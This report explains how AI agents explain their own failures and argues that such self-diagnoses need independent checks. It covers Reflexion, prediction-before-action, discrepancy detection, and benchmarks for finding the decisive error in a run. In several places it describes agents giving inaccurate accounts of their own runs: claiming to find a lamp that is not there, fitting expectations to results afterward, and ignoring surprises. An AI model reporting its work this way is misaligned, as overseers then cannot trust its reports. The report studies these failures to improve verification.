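# How AI agents diagnose their own errors, and why their diagnoses need independent checks

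## What a self-diagnosis is

A self-diagnosis is an AI agent's own account of why it failed at a task. An agent is a language model that works in steps, sending a command to a tool and reading the result before choosing its next command. When a run fails, the agent is an obvious source of an explanation because it has a record of the run and can write an explanation in seconds. Developers rely heavily on such explanations. In one common design, the agent writes about its failed attempt and reads the text before it tries again. Researchers call this text a reflection. It usually contains a diagnosis of what caused the failure and some advice on what to do instead, and the advice can be good even when the diagnosis is wrong.

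### A failed run and the records it leaves

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) includes a failed run from ALFWorld, a set of simulated households that an agent explores by typing commands. The task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. After opening several drawers, the agent went to desk 1 and read a list of the objects there, which included both a mug and a desk lamp. It picked up the mug but then began searching for a lamp elsewhere. It tried to go to desk 1, where it already was, and nothing happened. It then went to desk 2, where the list of objects didn't include a lamp. The agent nevertheless wrote, "Now I find a desklamp (1)," and gave the command to use it. It got the reply "Nothing happens," tried the same command again with the same result, and the attempt counted as a failure.

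The model in this run produced only text. Other software, called the harness, carried out its commands in the simulated room, returned the replies and determined when the attempt was over. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists four elements that every agent harness must have: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; control over what enters and leaves the model's context, meaning the text it can read at a given moment; and mechanisms such as limits and verification. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) also makes the harness responsible for how a system recovers from failures, so the harness usually determines whether the model is asked for a reflection.

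*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a division of labour in which the model does the reasoning, while the harness runs every tool call and logs every step. From here on, "the log" means the harness's record of actions and results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses a wider term, "transcript", which also includes the model's reasoning. The difference matters in the mug run, where the transcript contains the sentence about finding a desk lamp. Its presence there is good evidence that the model wrote it, but no evidence that a lamp stood on desk 2.

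A run therefore leaves a plan, a log and, in most practical uses, a final report to the user. The model writes the plan and the report, but not the log. Some developers also prevent the agent from changing the log. In *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), agents spent about nine weeks adjusting the settings of a program that solves logical formulas. They could read the record of earlier experiments but not change it, and the harness took every measurement that counted.

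Someone or something still has to decide whether the task succeeded. A checker is a test outside the model that does this. Anthropic's example is an agent that tells a customer "Your flight has been booked": the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, and a checker looks there. (Final reports can also leave things out, a problem of its own.)

### The Reflexion procedure

Reflexion, the method that Shinn and colleagues introduced with the mug run, set the pattern for much later work. It runs as follows.

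1. The agent attempts the task, which leaves a sequence of actions and replies.
2. An evaluator scores the attempt. Depending on the task, Shinn and colleagues used a comparison with the known answer, a set of program tests, a further call to a language model or a simple rule. The rule for ALFWorld called for a reflection when the agent had repeated an action and received the same reply for more than three cycles, or had taken more than 30 actions.
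3. After a failure, a language model reads the attempt, the score and any earlier reflections, and writes a new reflection in ordinary prose.
4. The new reflection goes into a memory that holds between one and three of them.
5. The environment starts again from the beginning, and the agent makes a new attempt with the stored reflections in its context.

The loop ends when the evaluator passes an attempt or the attempts run out. The model's weights, the numbers set in training, don't change during the loop, so whatever the agent has learned is contained in a few sentences of text.

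In 2023, Reflexion solved 91% of the problems on HumanEval, a benchmark in which a model writes short Python functions from descriptions, compared with 80% for GPT-4 without reflection. Reflexion detected failures by running at most six tests that the model had written itself, and its performance depended heavily on those tests. On MBPP, a similar benchmark, 16.3% of the solutions that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval, and Reflexion did slightly worse than plain GPT-4 (77.1% against 80.1%).

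Shinn and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately, on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60% of them, and the full method solved 68%. The score stayed at 60% when the agent ran tests but wrote no reflections, and fell to 52% when it wrote reflections but ran no tests, because it could not tell when its program was already right and kept editing it. Written reflection therefore improved the score only when the agent also had results from running code.

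Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) point out in *Honest Lying* that the procedure assumes the reflection gives the true cause of the failure, but no step tests this. The evaluator judges only the attempt, not the reflection. After the failed mug run, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp first and then the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. In the second attempt it went to desk 1, still picked up the mug first, gave the same command to use the lamp, and succeeded. The search order evidently hadn't caused the failure; the agent had tried to use a lamp that was on another desk. The successful second attempt made the agent's account easy to accept, and Shinn and colleagues accept it in their caption to the run.

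Later methods train the lesson into the model's weights instead of keeping it in the context. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) compare successful and failed runs by nine models and train an agent on recoveries that a verifier has confirmed. One of their reasons is that a model critiquing its own failed run will rarely contradict a tool result that looks well formed but is wrong.

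### Free reflections and structured records

A Reflexion-style reflection is free text, or nearly so. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) reproduces a typical prompt, in which an agent lost in a maze must state, in at most five sentences, the strategy it followed, the specific reason that strategy failed, and one different strategy for the next attempt. Dixit and colleagues tried a stricter format, in which the agent must quote the failed step exactly, then give a root cause and a new plan. In both formats the agent must name a single cause, but it doesn't have to say how sure it is or what would show it to be mistaken.

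A structured record can require more information. The reference record here has six fields, and the table shows them filled in for the mug run. The entries are illustrative and were written after the run, and the confidence figures are invented.

| Field | Who supplies it | Entry for the mug run |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Agent, before acting | The command will switch the lamp on |
| Observation | Harness | "Nothing happens", twice, at desk 2 |
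| Candidate causes | Agent | (a) The lamp is out of reach from desk 2; (b) the agent must find the lamp before the mug; (c) the simulator does not accept this command |
| Confidence in each | Agent | (a) 0.7; (b) 0.1; (c) 0.2 |
| Proposed test | Agent | With the mug already in hand, go to desk 1 and give the same command |
| Result | Harness | The lamp turns on |

If (b) or (c) had been the cause, the command should have failed again at desk 1. It worked, which leaves (a). The agent ran this test by accident in its second attempt, but had no field for noting that the result counted against its own explanation.

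Recent systems come close to keeping such a record. *Second-Order Problem Solving for Recursive Self-Improvement in Formal Verification* (Jiang, Vempaty and Jagmohan, 2026) describes a system that revises the workflow of agents writing computer-checked proofs and programs. Each hypothesis about a failure must include the operation at fault, the observations for and against the hypothesis, a testable prediction and a proposed check. The system then runs the check and keeps the result. In *EvoSCM* (2026), the agent commits to a separate prediction for each candidate cause before it runs an experiment, then compares all the predictions with the outcome.

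Agents seldom work this way unless the harness requires it. Jiang and colleagues examined 134 attempts by an ordinary self-improving agent. In 86, the agent just applied a fix. In 44, it proposed a mechanism for the failure, but it checked whether the mechanism was real in only 15 of those. Wang and colleagues' solver project asked agents to justify changes but did not require a formal hypothesis, and 752 of its 4,559 records contain a prediction. The agents in both projects could have tested their explanations, or at least stated them in testable form, so they seem to have lacked the habit more than the ability.

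### Three things an agent may diagnose

The question "what went wrong?" can be about three different things. The first is a fault in the world the agent works on, such as a defect in the robot software that agents examine in *RoboDx* (2026). Such a fault exists whether or not the agent looks for it. The second is a mistaken action by the agent itself, visible in its log, such as the command to use a lamp from the wrong desk. The third is what in the model's processing caused the mistake, such as what led it to write that it had found a lamp when the list in front of it contained none. The log fits two explanations equally well: the model may have carried the lamp over from the list for desk 1, or it may have written what its plan called for next.

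Even the first two are easy to confuse. Jiang and colleagues describe a proof that fails because of an unknown identifier. The same error message appears whether the model forgot to write a definition, which is the obvious explanation, or wrote it and faulty surrounding software discarded it before the proof reached the compiler. One can tell these cases apart by comparing the model's raw answer with the file the compiler received, restoring the missing definition and compiling again.

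A comparison of that kind cannot reveal the inner reason for a mistaken action. Another model or a person can find the action by reading the log, and the agent can do the same without any special knowledge of itself. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) cites earlier findings that a model can answer correctly while its explanation omits, misattributes or contradicts the basis for the answer. An agent that is good at finding bugs in robots may thus be poor at finding its own mistakes, and an agent that finds its mistakes may not know why it made them. Evidence about one object of diagnosis does not necessarily apply to another, so the later sections name the object each study concerns.

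### Whether a useful reflection has to be true

This report examines the thesis that a self-diagnosis is a hypothesis, a reasonable place to start but one to believe only after it passes a test that could have shown it false. The opposing view is that this standard is too strict. A reflection is meant to improve the next attempt, and the checker will judge that attempt anyway, so if the attempt succeeds, nobody needs proof that the reflection was true. The mug run is a fair example of a false diagnosis that did no harm, since the useful part of the text was the location of the lamp.

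Some training methods apply this view directly. In *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025), a model that fails writes a reflection and tries again, and training rewards the words of the reflection if and only if the second attempt succeeds. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) trains on retrospections without requiring a successful retry. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) instead ranks truthfulness first among five principles and rewards the other four only if the reflection is truthful.

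Experimental support for the permissive view is weaker than it looks. Renze and Guven (2024), in *Self-Reflection in LLM Agents*, gave nine models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and had them reflect on their wrong answers in several ways. Every kind of reflection raised the score, including one that contained no diagnosis and told the model only that it had been wrong. But the models could see the correct answer while writing the fuller reflections, though a program later removed it from the text. They also retried only the questions they had got wrong, so the score could not fall.

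The best recent evidence comes from *DecompGym* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 models on writing programs for hard optimization problems. After a failure, retries that followed a reflection succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 39% for retries from scratch. The reflecting agents also received their old code, so the difference can't be attributed to the diagnosis alone. The agents did best when a judge had already supplied most of the diagnosis by rejecting the method and naming the defect. Their next attempt then succeeded in 41 of 44 cases, compared with 25 of 64 when they were told only that the result had missed its target.

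Other results suggest that a diagnosis is more useful when it is true. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *BenchTrace*, tested whether agents avoid a known type of mistake after reflecting on an earlier instance of it. Agents avoided it in 48.5% of cases when the model had noticed the failure, located it and explained it correctly, and in 37.3% otherwise. Finding the right steps was not enough, since agents did slightly worse in those cases than in the rest. These results are correlational and come from 2025 models, and many agents avoided the mistake even after a faulty reflection. Weatherhead and colleagues had eight models invent trick questions under strict rules, criticize their failures and try again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but 484 of the 567 failed retries broke the same kind of rule as before, which suggests that the models had not understood their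 errors.

The harm a false diagnosis does depends on how it is used. With a reliable checker and easy retries, it wastes an attempt. It does more harm when nobody can repeat the task, when an engineer replaces a part because of it, or when the agent stores it as a lesson for later. Jiang and colleagues measured a similar effect in their system, which uses each diagnosis to make a lasting change to a workflow. When the system could still form hypotheses but not test them, with the same 24-hour budget, the success rate fell from 71.2% to 63.4% on proofs and from 59.2% to 33.0% on verified programs.

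## Recording the expected outcome before acting

An agent can look for the cause of a failure only once it has a sign that the run went wrong. Sometimes that sign is an error message or a failed test. Many faulty runs produce neither, and then the only sign is a difference between what happened and what should have happened.

Suppose an agent is about to export records from a database table to a file. The table held 10,000 records when the agent last counted them, so before starting the job it writes down that the file will have 10,000 rows, give or take 50 to allow for records added or deleted in the meantime. The job finishes with no error message, but the harness counts 9,400 rows.

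A discrepancy is a difference between the predicted and observed outcomes that is larger than the stated tolerance, or |o − p| > t for a predicted value p, an observed value o and a tolerance t. Here the agent predicted 10,000 rows and observed 9,400, a difference of 600, which is twelve times the tolerance of 50. A file of 9,960 rows would have been within the tolerance, and the agent would have had nothing to explain. A discrepancy does not by itself establish whether anything is broken, or what.

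### What makes a prediction usable

A usable prediction specifies something measurable, a tolerance and a time for the check. "The export should work" is too vague because almost any file would satisfy it.

| Part | Vague | Precise |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | The export should work | Rows in the output file, without the header |
| Tolerance | Roughly 10,000 | From 9,950 to 10,050 |
| Time of checking | When it's done | Once, after the job's process has ended |

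The time matters because a count made while the job is still writing would be low even if nothing was wrong. The tolerance should reflect how much the quantity normally varies. *Expectations for agents with goal-driven autonomy* (Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Cox, 2020) describes an underwater vehicle whose software predicts a range for quantities such as speed, because exact predictions of complex motion would produce false discrepancies. The range can also change as a plan proceeds. *Is Everything Going According to Plan?* (Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder, 2019) gives the example of a vehicle that has between 40 and 42 litres of fuel and should burn 5 on the next leg, so the expected range becomes 35 to 37. A reading of 33 is then a discrepancy, even if 33 litres would be enough for the rest of the trip.

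### Why the prediction has to come first

Suppose the agent states its expectation only after seeing the 9,400 rows. It might write that it expected somewhat fewer than 10,000 because exports often drop a few invalid records, but it could have written much the same sentence about 9,900 rows or 8,000. A match is evidence that the job worked only if a faulty job would have been less likely to produce one, and an expectation fitted to the result will match whether or not the job worked. This can happen without dishonesty, because the result is in the agent's context while it writes and can influence the text. In the mug run, nobody recorded what the agent expected from the lamp command, so any expectation attributed to it now is a reconstruction.

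Agent designs differ in when they record the expected outcome. In *InfiGUIAgent* (2025), a model that operates graphical interfaces writes down what it expects each action to do, then checks this at the next step. In *SAMULE* (2025), a conversational agent predicts the user's reply, compares it with the real one and reflects only if they differ significantly. Because the agent decides what counts as significant, it can still excuse a bad prediction afterwards. In *Q-Reflector* (2026), the model looks at the screen before and after an action, then writes the conditions the action should have met and gives a verdict. The action comes with a description of its intent, which limits how freely the model can fit the conditions to the result, but conditions written afterwards are still weaker evidence than those fixed in advance. The simplest safeguard is for the harness to store the prediction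 before it runs the tool.

### Expectations in earlier AI systems

Researchers built systems around such comparisons long before language models. Schmill, Oates and colleagues (2008), in *The Role of Metacognition in Robust AI Systems*, describe the Meta-Cognitive Loop, a component that developers attach to another AI system, called the host. The host gives the loop predictions of how its actions will change its sensor readings and internal state. The loop detects any violation of these predictions, assesses what might have caused it and guides the host towards a repair.

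The running example is a program that learns by trial and error where to find a reward on a grid. As it moves onto the reward square, it predicts that one coordinate will fall by one, the other will stay the same and the reward will arrive. The coordinates change as predicted, but no reward arrives because someone has moved it. The loop considers two kinds of fault, a broken sensor and an outdated model of the grid, and recommends a repair such as exploring more or discarding what the program has learned. If the same prediction fails again, the loop lowers its confidence in that repair and tries the next.

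An earlier version of the loop went straight from detecting a violated expectation to attempting a repair. Schmill and colleagues added a diagnosis step because one violation can point to several faults, and because some faults become plausible only when several signs occur together. The loop assigns a probability to each possible cause and considers a violation resolved only after verifying that the repair is working. When the researchers changed the rewards on an eight-by-eight grid, learners with the loop outperformed ordinary learners in a variety of settings. They also acknowledged that a programmer could easily have anticipated the few choices this learner had to make and hand-coded them.

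Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010), in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*, let an agent change its goal in response to unexpected events. In the cycle Dannenhauer and colleagues describe, the agent detects a discrepancy, explains it, formulates possible new goals and selects one to pursue. In their example, a naval convoy is delivering equipment when an escort ship meets an unknown vessel. The agent can send the convoy back to port, or hold it in place while the escorts identify the vessel. Similarly, the export agent could set aside the goal of delivering the file and adopt a new one, accounting for the 600 rows.

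An agent can also have expectations about its own reasoning. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe a rule that whenever an agent finds a discrepancy, its next round of reasoning should produce an explanation. They imagine a self-driving car with a mechanical fault that makes it stop much sooner than its model predicts. The car can't explain this, which triggers a check of the model. But the rule requires only that there be an explanation, so a false one would satisfy it.

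Kim, Islam and Goel (2026) combine this tradition with a language model in *A Metacognitive Architecture for Correcting LLM Errors in AI Agents*. Their agent, SAMI, introduces online students to one another using facts that ChatGPT extracts from their posts. It has a self-model that lists each of its tasks with the inputs, outputs and method. When a student complains, "I don't live in New York," SAMI compares the complaint with the task descriptions, picks the task that went wrong, applies a stored repair and explains what it did. In 20 test cases based on student data, it identified both the task and the type of error in 15 and corrected the stored facts in 18. However, SAMI had made no prediction that could have exposed the error, so it would have kept the wrong location if the student hadn't complained.

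### Language models that predict tool results

In other recent work, models make the prediction themselves. Guo, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues (2025), in *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents*, trained a small model both to call tools and to predict whether each call would pass a benchmark's check or end in an error. Its predictions were right 93.6% of the time. Always predicting success would have been right about 73% of the time, since 72.8% of its calls succeeded.

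Guo and colleagues used the predictions to decide what to run. The model drafted several calls, predicted the result of each and ran the most promising one, or refused the request if none seemed likely enough to pass. It refused 23.8% of requests with one draft per request and 13.3% with 64 drafts. In both cases, about 94.5% of the calls it ran were correct. Choosing a call before running any is useful for payments or bookings, where an agent can't make several real attempts and keep the best. But a forecast of "pass" or "error" would not have caught the missing rows, because the export job reported no error.

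In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict an environment's full reply, such as the text a terminal prints after a command. On ordinary agent tasks, 78.3% of the explicit predictions in one model's reasoning were correct, up from 69.9% before the training. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, rose from 33.25% to 39.55%.

One task shows how a better prediction can help. A mail server was rejecting a recipient as unknown. Before the training, the model predicted that new routing settings would be enough, and it tried variants until time ran out. After the training, it predicted that the server would reject the recipient before it checked the routing. The model changed the recipient list instead, and the task succeeded. The accuracy figures cover only the turns in which the model wrote a prediction, and even after training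 more than a fifth of those predictions were wrong. At that error rate, a discrepancy will often mean that the agent misunderstood its environment, not that the environment is faulty.

Agents with access to predictions don't always use them well. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026), agents could consult a simulator before acting but seldom did. On agent tasks, most models outside the GPT-5 family did worse on average with the simulator than without it.

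Agents also tend to ignore surprises. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) reports that many agents continue with their original plan after an unexpected change in the environment. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested agents in environments that contained a complete solution to the task. On Terminal-Bench, agents found the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50% of cases. In AppWorld, another benchmark, they saw it in over 90% of attempts and used it in fewer than 7%. Some agents may have had good reason not to use the solution, but the gap is large. It is safer to have the harness compare the expected and actual numbers, such as 10,000 and 9,400, because simple subtraction doesn't require a language model.

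### When a discrepancy misleads

*Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) provides direct evidence of how well discrepancies between expected and actual outcomes reveal errors. In a text game called Coin Collector, agents using one family of planning methods ended up in a different room from the one named in their plan in 809 of 3,953 planning rounds. In 805 of those 809 rounds, the game rejected a later action in the same plan. A discrepancy was therefore an almost certain sign of trouble, but its absence did not reliably indicate success. Of the 3,144 rounds in which every move led to the planned room, only 1,137 (36%) succeeded.

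A mismatch between the predicted and actual outcomes can reliably indicate an error without showing where the error is. Suppose 600 of the 10,000 records were duplicates, and the job correctly removed them. The file is then right, and the prediction was wrong because the agent had mistaken beliefs about the table. An agent that assumes the job is at fault may "repair" it and put the duplicates back.

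The observation can be wrong too. *ToolGate* (2026) examined 309 tool calls in which the model had the right answer before the call and the tool then gave a wrong result about an image. In 43 of them, the model changed to a wrong answer. Models also misread correct evidence. *Reflection with Action-Induced Visual Differences for Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) analysed 61 failures and attributed 43 to the model misidentifying what had changed on the screen. The other 18 arose because the model identified the change but misjudged whether the action had succeeded.

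A wrong result can also match a wrong expectation. Suppose a faulty filter leaves out 600 valid customers, and the agent uses that filter both to predict the row count and to run the export. It predicts 9,400 rows, gets 9,400 and sees no discrepancy. A more precise prediction wouldn't help, because the prediction and the export rely on the same faulty filter. The agent needs to base its prediction on something else, such as the size of last month's file.

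In a random environment, a discrepancy may not involve an error. For actions with several possible effects, Muñoz-Avila and colleagues count a discrepancy only when the result matches none of them. For a quantity, the tolerance determines how often chance alone will produce a discrepancy. If row counts from healthy exports follow a normal distribution around 10,000 with a standard deviation of 25, about 5% will fall outside 9,950 to 10,050. A count of 9,940 could easily be one of these, so repeating the job would be sensible. A count of 9,400 is 24 standard deviations below the mean, too far for chance to be a plausible explanation. Some values are impossible to predict. For these, the model that Zuo and colleagues trained sometimes predicts only the format of the output, which an agent can still check.

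A prediction that a file will have 10,000 rows can be correct even if every price is missing, so checking the row count won't reveal the problem. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to turn on several beacons. It turns one on, confirms that the light is on and moves to the next, and then an opponent switches the first one off. An agent that checks only the effects of its latest action will miss this, but one that compares the whole state of the world with its prediction will notice.

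### What too many predictions cost

An agent shouldn't try to predict everything, because each extra prediction adds another chance of a false alarm. If an agent makes 20 independent predictions about an export, and each has a 5% chance of failing when nothing is wrong, about 64% of healthy runs (1 − 0.95²⁰) will produce at least one discrepancy. Other discrepancies are real but irrelevant. An agent that predicts the whole state of its world will stop to replan when it finds unexpected mud, even if the mud is nowhere near its route. In *Problem Recognition, Explanation and Goal Formulation*, Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues therefore distinguish benign anomalies from those that pose a problem for the agent.

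Checking takes time, power and tool calls. Dannenhauer and colleagues proved that minimizing the resources used for sensing is PSPACE-hard, so no known efficient method works in every case. A practical alternative is to work backwards from the goal and check only the conditions that the remaining steps need. Of the approaches that Muñoz-Avila and colleagues compare, this one requires the least sensing, although the agent must know its goal and have a complete plan. If the next step after the export is to send invoices, the agent would check that every order is in the file and has a price, and it could ignore how the rows are sorted.

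## What counts as the cause of a failure, and how often models find it

The export agent from the last section predicted 10,000 rows, but the harness counted 9,400. Suppose the 600 missing rows are valid customers, and the agent lost them because it copied a filter from an old script, and the filter leaves out anyone without a postcode. Several facts about this run could count as the cause of the failure, and they call for different responses.

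The short file is a symptom, where the failure became visible. The empty postcode fields are a contributing condition. The filter would have done no harm without them, but a careful agent would have handled them. Copying the filter is the decisive error, the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. If the agent often copies old code without reading it, that is a recurring habit, and it will cause failures in other jobs even after someone repairs this file. It takes more than one run to establish a habit, and further runs to show that a repair has removed it.

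A symptom is easy to mistake for the cause of a failure. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case where one worker makes a planning error, a second acts reasonably on the bad plan, and a third runs a check that exposes the defect. Blaming the third worker would confuse detecting the failure with causing it.

### Two definitions of the decisive step

Researchers usually define the decisive error by imagining the run with one change. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, state the definition formally. Keep everything before step t as it was, replace the action at step t with a correct one, and let the agents continue from there. If the new run succeeds, step t is a decisive error, and the earliest such step is the root cause:

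t_cause = min { t : the run succeeds once step t is corrected }

One can test such a claim by making the change. *TrajAudit* (2026), a study of coding agents, corrected the step that annotators had blamed and resumed the agent from there. It notes that if the agent then succeeds, the step was on a causal path to the failure but wasn't necessarily the only cause. A single rerun is also weak evidence either way, because language models choose their actions partly at random. The resumed agent may succeed by luck or fail because of a new mistake.

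The definition also depends on a judgement about what counts as a mistake. An inspired action at step 1 could have rescued almost any run, but that doesn't make the ordinary action an error. Someone has to decide what the agent should have done at each step, and experts often disagree.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a stricter definition. They look for the point of no return, the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails:

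t_no return = min { t : every feasible continuation after step t fails }

Under this rule, an early mistake is not decisive if a later part of the system is supposed to catch it. If one agent invents a fact and a verifier misses it two steps later, Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to the verifier.

Under the two definitions, different steps in the export run count as the cause of the failure if the agent has to check the file and the harness sends it to a client as soon as the agent approves it.

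| Step | What the agent does | Would correcting this step rescue the run? | Could the run still succeed afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the description of the table | There is no mistake to correct | Yes |
| 2 | Writes a query with the copied filter | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Runs the query and gets 9,400 rows | There is no mistake to correct | Yes |
| 4 | Checks the file and approves it | Yes | No, the client has the wrong file |

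The decisive error is at step 2 and the point of no return is at step 4. A developer who looks at step 2 will change how the agent writes queries, while one who looks at step 4 will change how it checks files, and both repairs are sensible.

The point of no return can't come before the decisive error. If step 4 is the first step after which the run can't succeed, then the run could still have succeeded after step 3, given a better action at step 4. Correcting step 4 could therefore have rescued the run. The decisive error is the earliest step whose correction could have done so, which means it is either step 4 or an earlier step.

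Annotators can't try every continuation of a run, so they have to judge when it could no longer be recovered. Their answer should depend on the agent, because a weak model may never recover from a bad query that a stronger one would notice on reading the file.

### When no single step is the cause

Now suppose there is no approval step, and the harness sends the file as soon as the job finishes. At step 2 the agent copies the filter, which drops 600 customers. At step 3 it adds a price lookup that leaves the price blank for 200 others, and at step 4 it runs the job. If the agent would still make one mistake on every rerun after the other was corrected, no single correction produces a correct file, so the run has no decisive error. It still has a point of no return at step 4, where the agent only ran a query that was already wrong.

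Mistakes can also be harmful only in combination. Suppose the agent exports prices in cents at step 2 and labels the column "euros" at step 3. Correcting either step would make the file usable. The definition counts step 2 as the cause only because it came first.

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) proposes a rule for failures with several causes, which is that the decisive error is the one whose correction reduces the failure most. The rule always gives an answer, but the answer depends on how one measures the failure. In the export with two defects, the decisive error is the filter if one counts faulty rows, since it accounts for 600 of the 800. If one counts lost revenue, and the 200 customers without prices are the largest accounts, the decisive error is the price lookup.

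Wang and colleagues apply the rule to a 15-step run in which three agents looked for the missing character in a short program. The agents answered "k", but the correct character was a backtick. At step 8 a web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions, at step 9 the coordinating agent passed them on without checking them, and at step 12 an assistant made up a solution. Wang and colleagues blame step 12 because correcting either earlier step would have helped but not fully resolved the failure. Their verdict is reasonable, but the answer was a single character, either right or wrong, so it's hard to say what partly resolving the failure would mean.

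Other researchers define the cause differently. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, choose the error whose later effects best explain the bad outcome, which need not be the earliest error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) records the origin of a failure, the earliest step at which the run left a good state in a way that led to the failure. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) marks every step that contributed. If an agent repeats a fruitless search, for example, the annotators excuse the first attempt as exploration and mark all the repeats. A benchmark has to score answers against one of these definitions, so a model that reasonably applies another will lose points.

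### Types of failure

Several groups have listed and named the mistakes that agents make repeatedly. In the BenchTrace benchmark, Huang and colleagues sort failures at three levels. A failure class is a broad group: system failures such as malformed output, strategy failures that unfold over many steps, and operation failures confined to one step. A failure mode is a recurring type of mistake within a class, and a failure instance is one occurrence at particular steps of a particular run. The mug run from the first section contains an instance of the mode they call feedback blindness, because the agent repeated the lamp command after reading "Nothing happens." This label accurately describes the agent's behaviour but doesn't explain why the lamp failed to turn on.

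Bi and colleagues distinguish ten modes according to where the failure appears.

| Where it appears | Modes |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Using irrelevant or misleading information; lacking essential information; overlooking information from earlier steps; departing from instructions |
| Control of the run | Stopping too early; continuing after the task is complete; repeating steps without reason |
| Action | Choosing an action that contradicts the reasoning; calling a tool incorrectly; hitting an error while a tool runs |

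A general list like this lets researchers compare different agents, but it can miss what matters in a given task. Huang and colleagues needed only four failure modes for planning group trips and 15 for simulated science experiments. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises developers to base their first list on runs of their own system.

Models find it hard to apply these labels. Bi and colleagues inserted failures into 303 successful runs, so they knew the step and type of each one. GPT-5.1, given the whole log and the list of failure types, named the right type in 18% of cases. The figure rose to 46% with their own method, which converts the log into a graph and checks for each type separately. An answer could propose several types, and they counted it as correct if any of them matched.

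### The Who&When benchmark

Most research on finding the decisive error uses Who&When, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents that pass work to one another. An algorithm assembled the teams for 126 runs, and people designed the teams for the other 58. The tasks involve web browsing and general reasoning. Experts labelled each run with the responsible agent, the decisive step and a written explanation. Wang and colleagues report that runs average 8.7 steps for the algorithm-built teams and 51.6 for the hand-built ones.

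The benchmark includes three ways of asking a model for the error.

- **All at once.** The model reads the whole log and names the agent and the step.
- **Step by step.** The model reads the log from the beginning and decides at each step, with only the earlier steps in view, whether the error has just occurred. It stops at the first yes.
- **Binary search.** The model decides which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step remains. A log of 50 steps takes about six such decisions.

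A long log can overwhelm a model that reads it all at once. A model that reads step by step judges each action before reading the consequences that would show a harmless-looking one to be a mistake. In a binary search, one wrong choice early rules out the right answer.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that the best accuracy in 2025 was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent but only 14.2% for identifying the decisive step, and that some methods did worse than chance. The agent is easier to identify because a team has fewer agents than its log has steps. Bi and colleagues add that some roles cause far more failures than others, so a model can score well by always naming the role that fails most often. They leave accuracy at naming the agent out of their own evaluation.

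### Results from 2026

Step accuracy has improved since then, mostly through specialized methods. The table shows the percentage of Who&When runs in which each method identified the exact annotated step.

| Method | Algorithm-built teams | Hand-built teams | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 16.4 | 5.8 | Jin and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 32.0 | 19.0 | Jin and colleagues |
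| DCFA with GPT-5 | 47.6 | 24.1 | Wang and colleagues |
| DCFA with DeepSeek-R1 | 53.2 | 22.4 | Wang and colleagues |
| ReCast | 45.4 | 33.3 | Jin and colleagues |

DCFA first has a model list suspicious steps and map how they depend on one another. It then estimates how correcting each step would change the final answer. This requires the correct answer to the original task, which an agent that has just failed usually doesn't have. ReCast uses a language model's internal activations as the model reads the log. A small network, trained on about 1,500 failed and 1,000 successful runs, uses these activations to rank the steps by how likely each is to be the root cause. An engineer can use the ranking to decide where to look, but it isn't a full diagnosis because it doesn't explain what went wrong.

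Training on labelled failures can also make up for a model's small size. *AgenTracer* reports that a small model trained this way outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on Who&When by up to 18 percentage points. The labels came from replaying runs with corrections and from inserting faults.

General progress in language models has improved diagnosis less than one might expect. GPT-5.6 Luna, from July 2026, has step-by-step scores close to the 34.1% and 15.5% that Wang and colleagues report for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Bi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did not consistently beat GPT-4o. On the long runs, *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found that closed commercial models had only a modest advantage over much smaller open ones. Stronger models have appeared since these tests, so the pattern may not last.

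Models often miss the exact step but come close. *DeFA* (2026) tested three recent models step by step on all 184 runs. The models named the exact step in 22–27% of cases and came within three steps of it in 59–61%. A margin of three steps on either side is lenient, though, because it covers seven steps, which is most of a typical run by an algorithm-built team.

Diagnosis is difficult partly because the logs are incomplete. Who&When records what each agent produced but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes a reliable answer impossible in at least 21% of the runs. They built a benchmark of 220 failures with complete records and gave a model tools for searching them. The model found the responsible agent in 65.9% of cases and the decisive step in 30.3%, compared with 54% and 17% when it saw only the outputs. When it could also rerun parts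 of the task, its step accuracy rose to 33.3%. Without the correct answer to the task, its accuracy on the complete records fell to 26.1%.

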